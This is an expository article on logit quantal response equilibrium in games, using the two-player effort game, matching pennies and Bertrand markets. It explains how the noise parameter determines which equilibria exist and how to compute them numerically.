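# Logit (quantal response) choice in competitive games: how the noise parameter changes which equilibria exist

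## Games, best responses and the logit choice rule

Game theory studies situations in which each person's payoff depends on what the others do as well. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a state of play in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. This assumes that people always find and take their best action, however small its advantage over the next best. Quantal response models drop that assumption. ("Quantal" describes a response that falls into separate categories, such as moving or staying, instead of varying by degrees.) In the most common of these models, the logit model, a player may take any available action, the probability of each action rises smoothly with its expected payoff, and a single number sets how noisy the choice is. The equilibria then depend on the noise as well as on the game, and some that exist when there is little noise do not exist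 when there is more.

### The effort game

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers, in money or some other unit the players care about, and players prefer higher payoffs to lower ones.

Two people work on a joint project. Each chooses high or low effort without seeing the other's choice. The weaker effort determines the project's value, which is 2 to each player if both choose high and 1 to each otherwise. Low effort costs c and high effort costs 2c, where c lies between 0 and 1. The table shows one player's payoff, with the value for c = 0.6 in brackets. The other player's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

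| | Partner chooses high | Partner chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2 − 2c (0.8) | 1 − 2c (−0.2) |
| Low effort | 1 − c (0.4) | 1 − c (0.4) |

This is the two-action version of the minimum-effort, or weakest-link, game. Goeree and Holt (2005) use these payoffs to introduce their experiments in *An experimental study of costly coordination*. Low effort is safe because it pays 0.4 whatever the partner does. High effort pays twice as much if the partner also chooses it, but loses money otherwise.

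A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others are doing. In the effort game, the best response is always to match the partner, since high gives 0.8 rather than 0.4 against a partner who chooses high, and low gives 0.4 rather than −0.2 against one who chooses low. A pure Nash equilibrium is one definite action for each player such that every action is a best response to the others. The effort game has two, both-high and both-low. Both players prefer both-high, but if they are at both-low, neither will switch alone because doing so lowers that player's payoff by 0.6.

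Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability for each action, and a player who faces a randomising partner compares expected payoffs, that is, payoffs averaged with the partner's probabilities as weights. Write p for the probability that the partner chooses high. High effort then has an expected payoff of 0.8p − 0.2(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.2, and low effort still pays 0.4. The expected advantage of high effort over low is therefore

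p − 0.6,

or p − c for a general cost. High effort is the better choice when the partner chooses it more than 60 per cent of the time, and the worse one when the partner chooses it less often than that. At exactly p = 0.6 the player is indifferent, and only an indifferent player has no reason to prefer one definite action to a coin toss. If both players choose high with probability 0.6, each is indifferent and neither gains by changing. That is the game's third equilibrium, a mixed Nash equilibrium. It is not an attractive one: the players fail to match 48 per cent of the time, and each earns 0.4 on average, no more than the safe action pays.

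The mixed equilibrium also moves the wrong way when the cost of effort changes. Its probability of high effort equals c, so raising the cost from 0.6 to 0.8 raises that probability from 0.6 to 0.8. The pure equilibria do not change with the cost, since both-high and both-low are equilibria for every c between 0 and 1. But in laboratory games with a continuous range of efforts, Goeree and Holt found that subjects chose lower efforts when effort was more expensive.

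The cost does change how much a player loses by making a mistake. At both-low, a player who switches to high loses c, or 0.6. At both-high, a player who switches to low loses 1 − c, or 0.4. A player who always picks the best action never incurs either loss, so the sizes of the losses don't affect which outcomes are Nash equilibria. They matter a good deal once players make mistakes, and make mistakes with small losses more often than those with large ones.

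### The logit rule

The logit rule is a formula for such mistakes. A player works out the expected payoff of each action, multiplies it by a number λ, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the result. For an action a with expected payoff π(a),

probability of a = exp(λπ(a)) / [sum of exp(λπ(b)) over all available actions b].

With two actions, the formula depends only on the difference in expected payoffs. If one action's expected payoff exceeds the other's by x, the player chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λx)).

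The parameter λ is the precision, and its inverse, μ = 1/λ, is the noise, measured in the same units as the payoffs. Machine learning researchers call the same formula softmax and μ the temperature. When the better of two actions has a payoff advantage of μ, a logit player chooses it with probability 0.73. The table shows how often a logit player chooses the better of two actions at three levels of precision. Two of the payoff advantages come from the effort game, where high effort has an advantage of 0.4 if the partner is certain to choose high, and low effort has an advantage of 0.6 if the partner is certain to choose low.

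| Precision λ | Noise μ | Advantage 0.4 | Advantage 0.6 | Advantage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

At λ = 0.2, a player picks the better action only slightly more often than a coin toss would, even when the payoff difference is a full unit. At λ = 4, a player whose partner is certain to choose high effort still chooses low effort 17 per cent of the time. If the partner is certain to choose low effort, the player chooses high effort only 8 per cent of the time, because that mistake loses more payoff.

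As λ falls to 0, payoffs stop mattering and the player chooses uniformly at random, with probability 1/n for each of n actions. Unless several actions tie for the highest expected payoff, the probability of the best action goes to 1 as λ grows without bound, and the player behaves as ordinary game theory assumes. A logit player who is indifferent between two actions chooses them with equal probability at every λ.

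The noise can be interpreted in several ways. A player may miscalculate the expected payoffs, or may find that working them out isn't worth the effort. The player may also choose exactly, but for reasons the economist's payoff table leaves out, such as a dislike of risk or concern for the partner, so that the choice looks random only from outside. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, allow both interpretations and add a third, in which the random terms are only a device for smoothing the sharp best response. The equations are the same under all three, but the third makes it least clear why the noise should have one size rather than another.

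### Beliefs that match choices

When a decision involves nobody else, the payoffs are given and the logit rule determines the choice probabilities. In a game, a player's expected payoffs depend on how the other players choose, and their choices are noisy too.

Suppose, at λ = 4, that a player is sure the partner will choose high effort. The player then chooses high effort with probability 0.83. The partner follows the same rule, so if the partner has the same belief, the partner also chooses high effort with probability 0.83, and the player was wrong to be sure. If both players instead believe the probability is 0.83, the advantage of high effort shrinks from 0.4 to 0.23 and each chooses it with probability 0.72, so that belief is wrong too. Each correction of the beliefs changes the choices, which makes the beliefs wrong again.

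A quantal response equilibrium, or QRE, is a point where this stops. It is a set of choice probabilities, one for each action of each player, such that every player's probabilities are the noisy response to everybody else's. Mathematicians call this a fixed point: put the probabilities in as beliefs, and the same probabilities come out as choices. A logit equilibrium is a QRE in which the noisy response is the logit rule. For the effort game, with p and q as the two players' probabilities of choosing high, the conditions are

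p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(q − 0.6))) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(p − 0.6))).

Each unknown sits inside an exponential on the other side, so in general no formula gives the solution and economists find it numerically.

A logit equilibrium is easier to check than to find, and a prisoner's dilemma gives a simple example. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, use one from an earlier experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller. Two players who cooperate earn 7 each and two who defect earn 4 each, while a lone defector earns 12 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting earns 5 more against a cooperator and 4 more against a defector, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Suppose instead that λ = 0.4 and each player expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.16. Cooperating then earns 4.16 less on average than defecting, so under the logit rule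 each player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.4 × 4.16)), which is again 0.16. Each player's behaviour matches the other's belief about it, so this is a logit equilibrium. In the experiment, randomly matched strangers cooperated between 10 and 20 per cent of the time, except in the first and last rounds. The match is only suggestive, since Goeree and colleagues chose λ for illustration and point out that a value that fits one experiment need not fit another.

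In a logit equilibrium, each player knows that the others are noisy and allows for it, so small errors can add up to large shifts in behaviour. In the traveler's dilemma, two people name claims and the lower claimant earns a bonus at the other's expense. In some versions of this game, the Nash equilibrium is the lowest possible claim, while the logit equilibrium puts nearly all the probability near the highest (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005, *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*).

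None of the three Nash equilibria of the effort game is a logit equilibrium when there is any noise. The two pure equilibria require probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which the logit rule never gives. The mixed equilibrium requires each player to choose high with probability 0.6 while indifferent, but an indifferent logit player chooses it with probability 0.5. So when economists say that a Nash equilibrium "survives" noise, they mean that a nearby logit equilibrium moves towards it as the noise shrinks.

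### Where the idea came from

The noisy choice rule began in psychology, before it was used in games. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person judging which of two stimuli is stronger compares perceived values that vary at random from one occasion to the next. In 1959 Duncan Luce started instead from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not change when further options become available. He deduced that choice probabilities must be proportional to a fixed value attached to each option. When that value is the exponential of a payoff, Luce's rule is the logit rule. The economist Daniel McFadden, who recalled in Access Magazine having drawn on Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce, turned these ideas into a practical statistical tool for studying choices such as how to travel to work. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden 1976) surveys that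 work and explains that a particular distribution of Thurstone's random terms yields Luce's formula.

The models so far concern one person choosing among fixed options. In games, players in a mixed equilibrium randomise on purpose, but in 1973 John Harsanyi showed that small private disturbances to each player's payoffs could produce the same pattern without deliberate randomising. Reinhard Selten let players take wrong actions by mistake, or "tremble", to find which Nash equilibria remained reasonable as the trembles vanished. Both theories used these disturbances to study players who optimise exactly. Rosenthal (1989), in *A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games*, instead made errors a permanent part of behaviour. Players did not have to choose best responses, and the only requirement was that the probability of a strategy never fall when its expected payoff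 rises. In the version Rosenthal used, the probabilities rose linearly with expected payoffs.

In 1992, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey added errors to a game to explain how people behaved in a laboratory experiment, but those errors did not depend on how much payoff a mistake lost. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995), they applied statistical models of individual choice to games. They defined the equilibrium as a fixed point, proved that one always exists, and fitted the logit version to data from a range of experiments. They also showed that as the error shrinks to zero, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria, though not necessarily every Nash equilibrium can be reached this way.

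Their existence proof guarantees at least one equilibrium but does not settle how many there are. The effort game has three equilibria with no noise. When choices are entirely random, payoffs no longer affect them, so the only equilibrium has both players choosing high effort half the time. Two of the three equilibria must therefore disappear at some noise level in between, but the definition does not give that level or identify which equilibrium lasts.

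## Choosing a noisy choice rule and its scale

Before solving for an equilibrium, a modeller has to decide how mistakes depend on payoffs, what units to measure the noise in, whether all players are equally noisy, and whether the noise enters their choices or their beliefs. Most applications use the logit rule with the same precision for all players. The logit rule is popular partly because it is convenient, and there are more substantive arguments for it too, but in some games a different rule reverses the prediction.

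### Logit from random payoff shocks

Suppose a player picks the action a with the highest π(a) + με(a), where π(a) is the action's expected payoff, ε(a) is a random shock that only the player observes, and μ sets the size of the shocks. The distribution of the shocks determines the choice probabilities. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel (extreme-value) distribution, where a draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)), the result is the logit rule.

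To see why logit follows, suppose the shock to action a happens to equal x. Action b then looks worse than a if b's own shock is below x + (π(a) − π(b))/μ, which has probability exp(−exp(−x) × exp((π(b) − π(a))/μ)). The shocks are independent, so the product of these probabilities over all the other actions is the chance that a looks best. The probability density of x itself is exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)), and multiplying by it gives

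exp(−x) × exp(−S × exp(−x)), where S = [sum of exp((π(b) − π(a))/μ) over all actions b, including a].

The integral of this expression over all x is 1/S. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(π(a)/μ) gives the logit formula with λ = 1/μ.

Each shock in the derivation has a standard deviation of about 1.28μ, so at μ = 0.25 a player in the effort game typically misjudges an action's payoff by about 0.32, which is large compared with payoff advantages of 0.4 and 0.6. The derivation doesn't explain why misjudgements should follow a Gumbel distribution, which is used here mainly because it gives the integral a simple solution.

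### Logit from entropy

The logit rule also follows from a problem with no shocks in it. Let the player choose the probabilities p(a) directly, so as to maximise

[sum of p(a)π(a)] − μ × [sum of p(a) log p(a)].

The first sum is the expected payoff. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The player gives up some expected payoff to keep the choice spread out, perhaps because singling out the best action takes effort, and μ sets how much that effort counts relative to payoff.

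At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain, so π(a) − μ log p(a) must be the same for every action. Then log p(a) equals π(a)/μ plus a constant, and p(a) is proportional to exp(π(a)/μ). In the effort game at μ = 0.25, a player who is sure that the partner will choose high effort scores 0.80 by choosing high for certain and 0.77 by tossing a coin. Choosing high with the logit probability, 0.83, gives the highest possible score, 0.85.

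A logit equilibrium is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each player's payoff includes the entropy term. *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games* (2011) contains a version in which every player has a separate noise level. In the large-population version in Osawa's *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (2026), an action used by a fraction x of the population earns a bonus of −μ log x, so rare actions become attractive and no action dies out. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the logit rule from robust control, a theory of decision-makers who doubt their own model, and notes the parallel with Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay's derivation, in which attention reduces the decision-maker's net payoff.

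### An argument from unrelated games

Both derivations put the logit form in at the start, through the Gumbel distribution or the entropy formula. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games*, start instead from conditions on predictions. They consider any method that assigns one or more predictions to every game, and impose three axioms on it:

- Narrow bracketing: if players play two unrelated games at once and their payoffs simply add up, then playing each game as predicted, independently of the other, is a valid prediction for the pair.
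- Expectation-monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff is never less likely than one with a lower expected payoff.
- Anonymity: swapping the players' names only swaps the predictions.

They prove that a method satisfying all three must predict only Nash equilibria, or only logit equilibria with a single λ.

The exponential comes from the bracketing axiom. The reason is easiest to see when the odds of choosing a better action over a worse one are a function h(x) of only the payoff difference x. If a player makes two unrelated choices independently, the odds of taking both better actions over both worse ones are the product of the separate odds, while the payoff differences add. The axiom therefore requires h(x + y) = h(x) × h(y), and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials, h(x) = exp(λx).

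The axioms also rule out players who make some kinds of costly mistake but never others. Suppose a player never turns down a free payoff of 1 but sometimes makes a mistake that costs 0.01 in another game. Now suppose the player faces 101 copies of that game together with the free payoff. Making the mistake in every copy and taking the free payoff has positive probability, but avoiding the mistake in every copy and turning down the free payoff has probability zero. The second option pays 0.01 more, so this violates expectation-monotonicity.

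The best argument for logit over its rivals is that, as Sandomirskiy and colleagues point out, no other quantal response equilibrium satisfies narrow bracketing. But their theorem requires the same λ in every game, whether the players are competing for pennies or for a year's salary, and experimenters usually find that λ varies between games. The axioms also make players neutral towards risk. Weakening them so that players need only avoid favouring an action whose whole distribution of payoffs is worse allows a wider family of equilibria, in which players may respond to an action's minimum or maximum payoff as well as its average.

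### Probit, the power rule and the units of payoff

The probit rule uses normally distributed shocks instead of Gumbel shocks. With two actions, the player chooses the better one with probability Φ(x/σ), where x is the payoff advantage, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the shocks, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The curve looks almost the same as the logit curve, but large mistakes are rarer. When the advantage doubles from σ to 2σ, the odds of choosing the better action rise from 5.3 to 43 under probit. Under logit, doubling the advantage squares the odds, so they would rise from 5.3 to only 28. With three or more actions, the probit probabilities have no simple formula, which is a practical reason to prefer logit.

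The power rule, which goes back to Luce, differs more. It makes the probability of each action proportional to its expected payoff raised to a power, π(a)^(1/μ). It follows from shocks that multiply the payoff instead of adding to it, if the logarithms of the shocks have Gumbel distributions. The exponent 1/μ has no units.

The table shows how the three rules respond to changes in payoffs. The player compares high and low effort and is certain that the partner will choose high effort. The noise in each rule is set so that all three give the same choice probabilities at the original payoffs.

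| Rule | Original payoffs (0.8 against 0.4) | All payoffs doubled (1.6 against 0.8) | 1 added to all payoffs (1.8 against 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Probit | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Power | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Logit and probit depend on payoff differences, so adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing, but doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. An estimate of λ therefore means little without its units. For the same behaviour, λ is a hundredth as large with payoffs in cents as with payoffs in dollars. The power rule depends on payoff ratios, so doubling every payoff has no effect, but adding a constant does. It also needs positive payoffs, so it can't be applied directly to the effort game, where high effort pays −0.2 when the partner chooses low. Adding a constant to make that payoff positive changes the predictions.

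Whether logit or the power rule is more realistic depends on the stakes. In the 2005 paper on regular equilibria, Goeree and colleagues observe that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. Logit predicts that choices become less variable as the stakes rise. Goeree and colleagues cite experiments by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices became no less variable when payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred, so the power rule fitted better.

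With independent shocks, all three rules also depend on how the modeller lists the actions. If the table lists low effort under two names, a logit player with λ = 4 who is sure that the partner will choose high effort chooses high effort with probability 0.71 instead of 0.83, even though the player's real options and payoffs are the same. With continuous strategies, the same problem arises in choosing a base measure, the distribution a player would follow if noise were infinite.

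### More sellers, higher prices?

In a Bertrand market, sellers of identical goods post prices at the same time and the customer buys from the cheapest. Bayer, Dong and Wu (2019), in *The impact of the number of sellers on quantal response equilibrium predictions*, show that when more sellers join, the average posted price falls under the power rule but can rise under logit. The result comes from Wu's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Pricing and Learning in Bertrand Markets* (2013), which notes that the logit prediction fits poorly with the general intuition that more competition lowers prices.

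A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose costs are zero, the customer will pay at most 1, and the rivals' prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With n sellers in total, a seller who posts price x makes the sale with probability (1 − x)^(n − 1).

| | Expected profit at price 0.2 | Expected profit at price 0.6 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sellers | 0.102 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 2.7 |
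| 10 sellers | 0.027 | 0.0002 | 0.027 | 171 |

As the number of rivals grows, the ratio of the low price's profit to the high price's profit rises, so a power-rule seller chooses the low price more often. But the difference between the two profits shrinks, because any one seller is now unlikely to sell at all. A logit seller therefore loses less by posting a poor price and does so more often. As the number of sellers grows without limit, every price earns almost nothing and logit sellers choose close to uniformly at random. The calculation only illustrates the mechanism, because rivals' prices in equilibrium are not evenly spread, but it shows that a logit prediction about competition may come from shrinking profit differences.

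Bayer and colleagues note that researchers often choose between the two rules based on the range of the payoffs, mathematical convenience or fit to their data. In this market, that choice can change the sign of the answer.

### Regular equilibria, without a formula

A modeller who does not trust any particular formula can assume only the properties that a sensible noisy response should have. Goeree and colleagues propose four: every action has positive probability; probabilities vary smoothly with expected payoffs; raising one action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, makes that action more likely; and an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff. They call a response function with these properties regular, and a fixed point of such functions a regular quantal response equilibrium.

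The last property is the one that payoff shocks can violate. If the shocks may have any distribution, a model can match any choices in a single game, which is the basis of a long dispute over whether quantal response equilibrium can be refuted. Even independent normal shocks can violate the property. For example, if three actions have payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, and the shock has a variance of 10 for the worst action and 0.01 for the other two, the worst action looks best about a quarter of the time, while the middle one almost never does. Requiring identically distributed shocks, or more generally shocks whose joint distribution stays the same when the actions are relabeled, prevents this.

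The four axioms still rule out some behavior. In the matching-pennies game below, Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left one time in six. Raising Row's payoff of 9 would not change how often Row plays Up, because Row's probabilities only have to keep Column indifferent. In every regular equilibrium, Row plays Up more than half the time and Column plays Left between a sixth and a half of the time. Only a sixth of all possible pairs of probabilities satisfy both conditions. Goeree and colleagues also prove that raising the 9 makes Row play Up more often in these regular equilibria, which matches how subjects behave in laboratory versions of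 the game.

The axioms give a region of possible predictions instead of a single point. They don't determine whether adding sellers raises or lowers prices, because logit and the power rule both satisfy them when payoffs are positive and can give different answers. A modeller needs a specific rule to find how many equilibria exist at a given noise level.

### One precision or several

Each player can have a separate λ. When Sandomirskiy and colleagues drop the anonymity axiom, they get this version of logit, along with hybrids in which some players follow logit and others always choose a best response. In the matching-pennies game, logit with a separate λ for each player can produce every point in the regular region, which is a sixth of all outcomes. *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* (Golman, 2011) shows that if both players must share one response function, whatever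 its form, the player with more at stake must make fewer mistakes. This cuts the region to about a tenth of all outcomes. If both players use logit with the same λ, only a curve remains, running from uniform random choice to the Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0.5, for example, Row plays Up with probability 0.77 and Column plays Left with probability 0.37.

People within one role differ as well, and experimenters usually pool their choices. Golman proves that averaging the choices of logit players with different λ does not produce the choices of a logit player. Suppose half the subjects have λ = 1 and half have λ = 8. When the better of two actions has an advantage of 0.4, the group chooses it 78 per cent of the time, as a single player with λ = 3.2 would. When the advantage is 1, the group chooses it 87 per cent of the time, as a player with λ = 1.9 would. No single λ fits both cases, and both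 values are below the group's average of 4.5. Golman reports that this bias is systematic, so fitting one λ to a mixed group makes its members look less rational than they are on average.

Some other distribution of independent and identical shocks can still reproduce the group's behaviour when there are two actions, but none can when there are four or more and the members differ. However, the average response is regular if every member's response is, which is a good reason to test the regularity axioms on pooled data before testing logit.

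### Noise in beliefs

In a quantal response equilibrium, players have exact beliefs but make noisy choices. In Evan Friedman's noisy belief equilibrium, from 2019, players always choose a best response to beliefs that vary at random. The median belief equals the opponent's true choice probability, and beliefs shift when the opponent's behaviour shifts.

Friedman made the change mainly because of the problem of units. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant never changes a best response, so it does not affect a noisy belief equilibrium either. Friedman proved that no regular quantal response equilibrium is unaffected by both changes, and pointed to experiments by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber in which multiplying the payoffs hardly affected behaviour. In any one game like matching pennies, where the only Nash equilibrium has both players randomising,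 the two theories allow exactly the same outcomes. They differ when an action is bad whatever the opponent does. A player with noisy beliefs never cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best response to every belief, yet some people do cooperate.

Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, measured noise in both actions and beliefs. They had 110 students play matching-pennies games without feedback and state how likely they thought each of the opponent's actions was. They then calculated how often each action would have occurred if the students had chosen best responses to their stated beliefs, and how often it would have occurred if the students had made noisy choices based on correct beliefs. Neither calculation matched the actual choices closely. Noise in actions mattered more for the players whose payoffs varied from game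 to game, and noise in beliefs mattered more for their opponents. A model with both kinds of noise is more realistic but harder to refute. In one of the games, it allows 51 per cent of all possible outcomes, while a model with either kind alone allows 15 per cent.

Beliefs may be noisy because people have seen only a few others play. In Osawa's sampling logit equilibrium, each member of a large population observes k randomly chosen others, treats that sample as the whole population, and applies the logit rule to the resulting payoffs. As k grows, the model approaches ordinary logit. If k is fixed and the logit noise goes to zero, it approaches a model in which people best respond exactly to small samples.

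Sampling adds to μ and also shifts probability toward actions with more variable payoff estimates. The logit rule is exponential, so an overestimate of a payoff changes the action's weight more than an equal underestimate does. Osawa calls this shift a variance premium. For two actions whose payoffs are linear in the population's choices, it favours the worse action, and it disappears when everyone chooses the same action, because every sample is then accurate. The correction for sampling is small only if the sample is large compared with 1/μ², which means hundreds of observations at μ = 0.1.

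Small samples can also remove equilibria. In the effort game, high effort is the better choice only when more than 60 per cent of others choose it, so a player who samples two others will see low effort as best if either of them chose it. Osawa's results imply that the game then has a single equilibrium at every positive level of logit noise, and that this equilibrium approaches everyone choosing low effort as the noise vanishes.

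## Finding the equilibria at a given noise level

To find the logit equilibria of a finite game, fix λ and write each action's expected payoff as a function of the other players' choice probabilities. The logit rule then gives the equations to solve. They are simplest in logarithms, because the sum at the bottom of the logit formula cancels. For any two actions a and b of the same player,

log p(a) − log p(b) = λ × (π(a) − π(b)).

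Each player's probabilities must also add up to 1, so there are as many independent equations as unknowns. Finding one solution takes some searching, and making sure that none have been missed is harder.

### Why there is always a solution

The proof uses Brouwer's theorem, by which a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixed point. Ma (2026) gives the proof in a few lines in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*.

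At any given noise level, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one logit equilibrium. Suppose p lists every player's choice probabilities and B(p) gives the players' logit responses to p. A logit equilibrium is then a point where p = B(p). The set of all possible p is closed and bounded, and it is convex because any weighted average of two such lists is another one. B maps this set into itself, since logit responses are also probabilities. B is also continuous, because expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities and payoffs, and the logit formula divides exponentials of those expected payoffs by a sum that is never zero. These are the conditions Brouwer's theorem requires for some p to satisfy p = B(p).

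The argument breaks down for exact best responses, which jump from one action to another when beliefs cross a threshold.

### The crossing diagram

In a symmetric game with two actions, a graph shows all the symmetric equilibria at once. The effort game has no other kind. Its logit response rises with the partner's probability of high effort, so if one player chose high effort more often than the other, the other's response would have to be the larger of the two, which is a contradiction. Both players therefore choose high effort with the same probability p, and the two equations reduce to one:

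p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(p − 0.6))).

Goeree and colleagues rearrange equations like this one so that the payoffs are on one side and the noise on the other:

p − 0.6 = (1/λ) × log(p/(1 − p)).

The left side is a straight line, the actual payoff advantage of high effort when the partner chooses it with probability p. The right side is the inverse logit curve, the advantage a logit player would need to choose high effort with probability p. At any noise level, the curve passes through zero at p = 0.5, falls without limit as p approaches 0, and rises without limit as p approaches 1. Equilibria are the points where the line and the curve cross. The table gives the heights of the line and the curve at several values of p.

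| p | Line: p − 0.6 | Curve at λ = 10 | Curve at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.60 | −0.69 | −1.73 |
| 0.01 | −0.59 | −0.46 | −1.15 |
| 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.22 | −0.55 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.14 | −0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1.15 |

At λ = 10, the line starts above the curve and crosses it between 0.001 and 0.01, between 0.6 and 0.7, and between 0.9 and 0.99. Narrowing each interval gives equilibria at about 0.0025, 0.67 and 0.978. At λ = 4, the line crosses the curve only once, at about 0.134, because the curve is at least as steep as the line everywhere. The upper two equilibria disappear at some λ between 4 and 10.

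The line always begins above the curve and ends below it, so the number of crossings is odd unless the two touch without crossing. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that finite games have an odd number of logit equilibria, apart from exceptional cases. A search that finds exactly two equilibria has therefore almost certainly missed one.

The diagram also separates the effects of noise and payoffs, since more noise only stretches the curve vertically and a change in the cost of effort only shifts the line. If the cost falls from 0.6 to 0.5 at λ = 10, the line rises by 0.1. The lowest equilibrium rises from 0.0025 to 0.007 and the highest from 0.978 to 0.993, so effort increases at both. The middle equilibrium falls from 0.67 to 0.5, so effort decreases there despite its lower cost, as it does at the mixed Nash equilibrium.

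With a third player, high effort yields its benefit only if both partners choose it, so its advantage becomes p² − 0.6, which is no longer linear in p. At λ = 10 the equilibria are at about p = 0.0025, 0.92 and 0.96. The low-effort equilibrium has hardly moved, but the upper two are so close together that slightly more noise would remove them.

### Two equations

When the players have different payoffs, an equilibrium has to be described with a separate probability for each player. Goeree and colleagues use another matching-pennies game in which Row earns far more from one match than from the other. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

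| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 10, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Let t be the probability that Row plays Top and r the probability that Column plays Right. Top pays 10 − 9r on average and Bottom pays 1 + r, so Top's advantage is 9 − 10r. Right pays 1 + t and Left pays 2 − t, so Right's advantage is 2t − 1. In the Nash equilibrium both advantages are zero, which gives t = 0.5 and r = 0.9. The logit equations are

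t = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(9 − 10r))) and r = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2t − 1))).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives one equation in t. A higher t raises r, and a higher r lowers Row's response, so the right side falls as t rises and can equal t at only one value of t. So the game has one logit equilibrium at each λ.

| λ | Top (t) | Right (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
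| 1 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.90 |

At λ = 1, the logit equilibrium is far from the Nash equilibrium because Column has little at stake. Right's payoff advantage is at most 1, so Column plays Right at most 73 per cent of the time, short of the 90 per cent that would make Row indifferent. Top therefore keeps an advantage of at least 1.7, and Row plays it at least 84 per cent of the time. As λ grows, Column responds more sharply to Row's frequent play of Top, and Row's probability of playing it falls back towards one half.

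### How a search goes wrong

The obvious way to solve the equations is to guess some probabilities, calculate the logit responses, use those as the next guess, and repeat. If the probabilities stop changing, they are an equilibrium. In the effort game at λ = 10, a first guess of 0.5 leads to 0.27, 0.035, 0.0035 and then 0.0025, where it stays. This is an equilibrium, but the calculation gives no sign that there are two others.

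A guess above 0.67 leads to 0.978 instead, and a guess leads to 0.67 itself only if it is exactly right. Near an equilibrium, each round multiplies a small error by the slope of the response, which in this game is λp(1 − p). The slope is 0.025 at the lowest equilibrium and 0.22 at the highest, so errors near both shrink quickly. At the middle equilibrium it is 2.2, so errors more than double each round.

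Repeated response can also fail to settle. Suppose one player's probability starts at 0.9 and the other's at 0.1, and both respond at the same time. The first player drops to 0.007 and the second rises to 0.95. They keep swapping, and eventually alternate between 0.978 and 0.0025 forever. Updating the players in turn prevents this, because the second player responds to the first player's new probability. But updating in turn does not help in the matching-pennies game at λ = 2. If Row is at 0.998, Column moves to 0.88, then Row to 0.60, Column to 0.60, and Row back to 0.998. The equilibrium, with Row at 0.86 and Column at 0.81, lies inside this loop.

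Root-finding routines avoid the cycles, but they can also miss equilibria. Newton's method replaces the equation by its tangent line at the current guess and takes the point where that line reaches zero as the next guess. Applied to the logarithmic equation of the effort game at λ = 10, it goes from 0.5 to 0.661 and then to 0.671, the equilibrium that repeated response cannot reach. Repeated response gives a different answer from the same starting guess, and neither method finds the equilibrium at 0.978.

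The result of Newton's method also depends on how the equation is written. Applied directly to p minus the logit response to p, the method moves from a starting guess of 0.4 to about 6, which is not a valid probability. With the logarithmic form, it moves from the same guess to 0.68. *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter with worked code, recommends logarithms for this reason.

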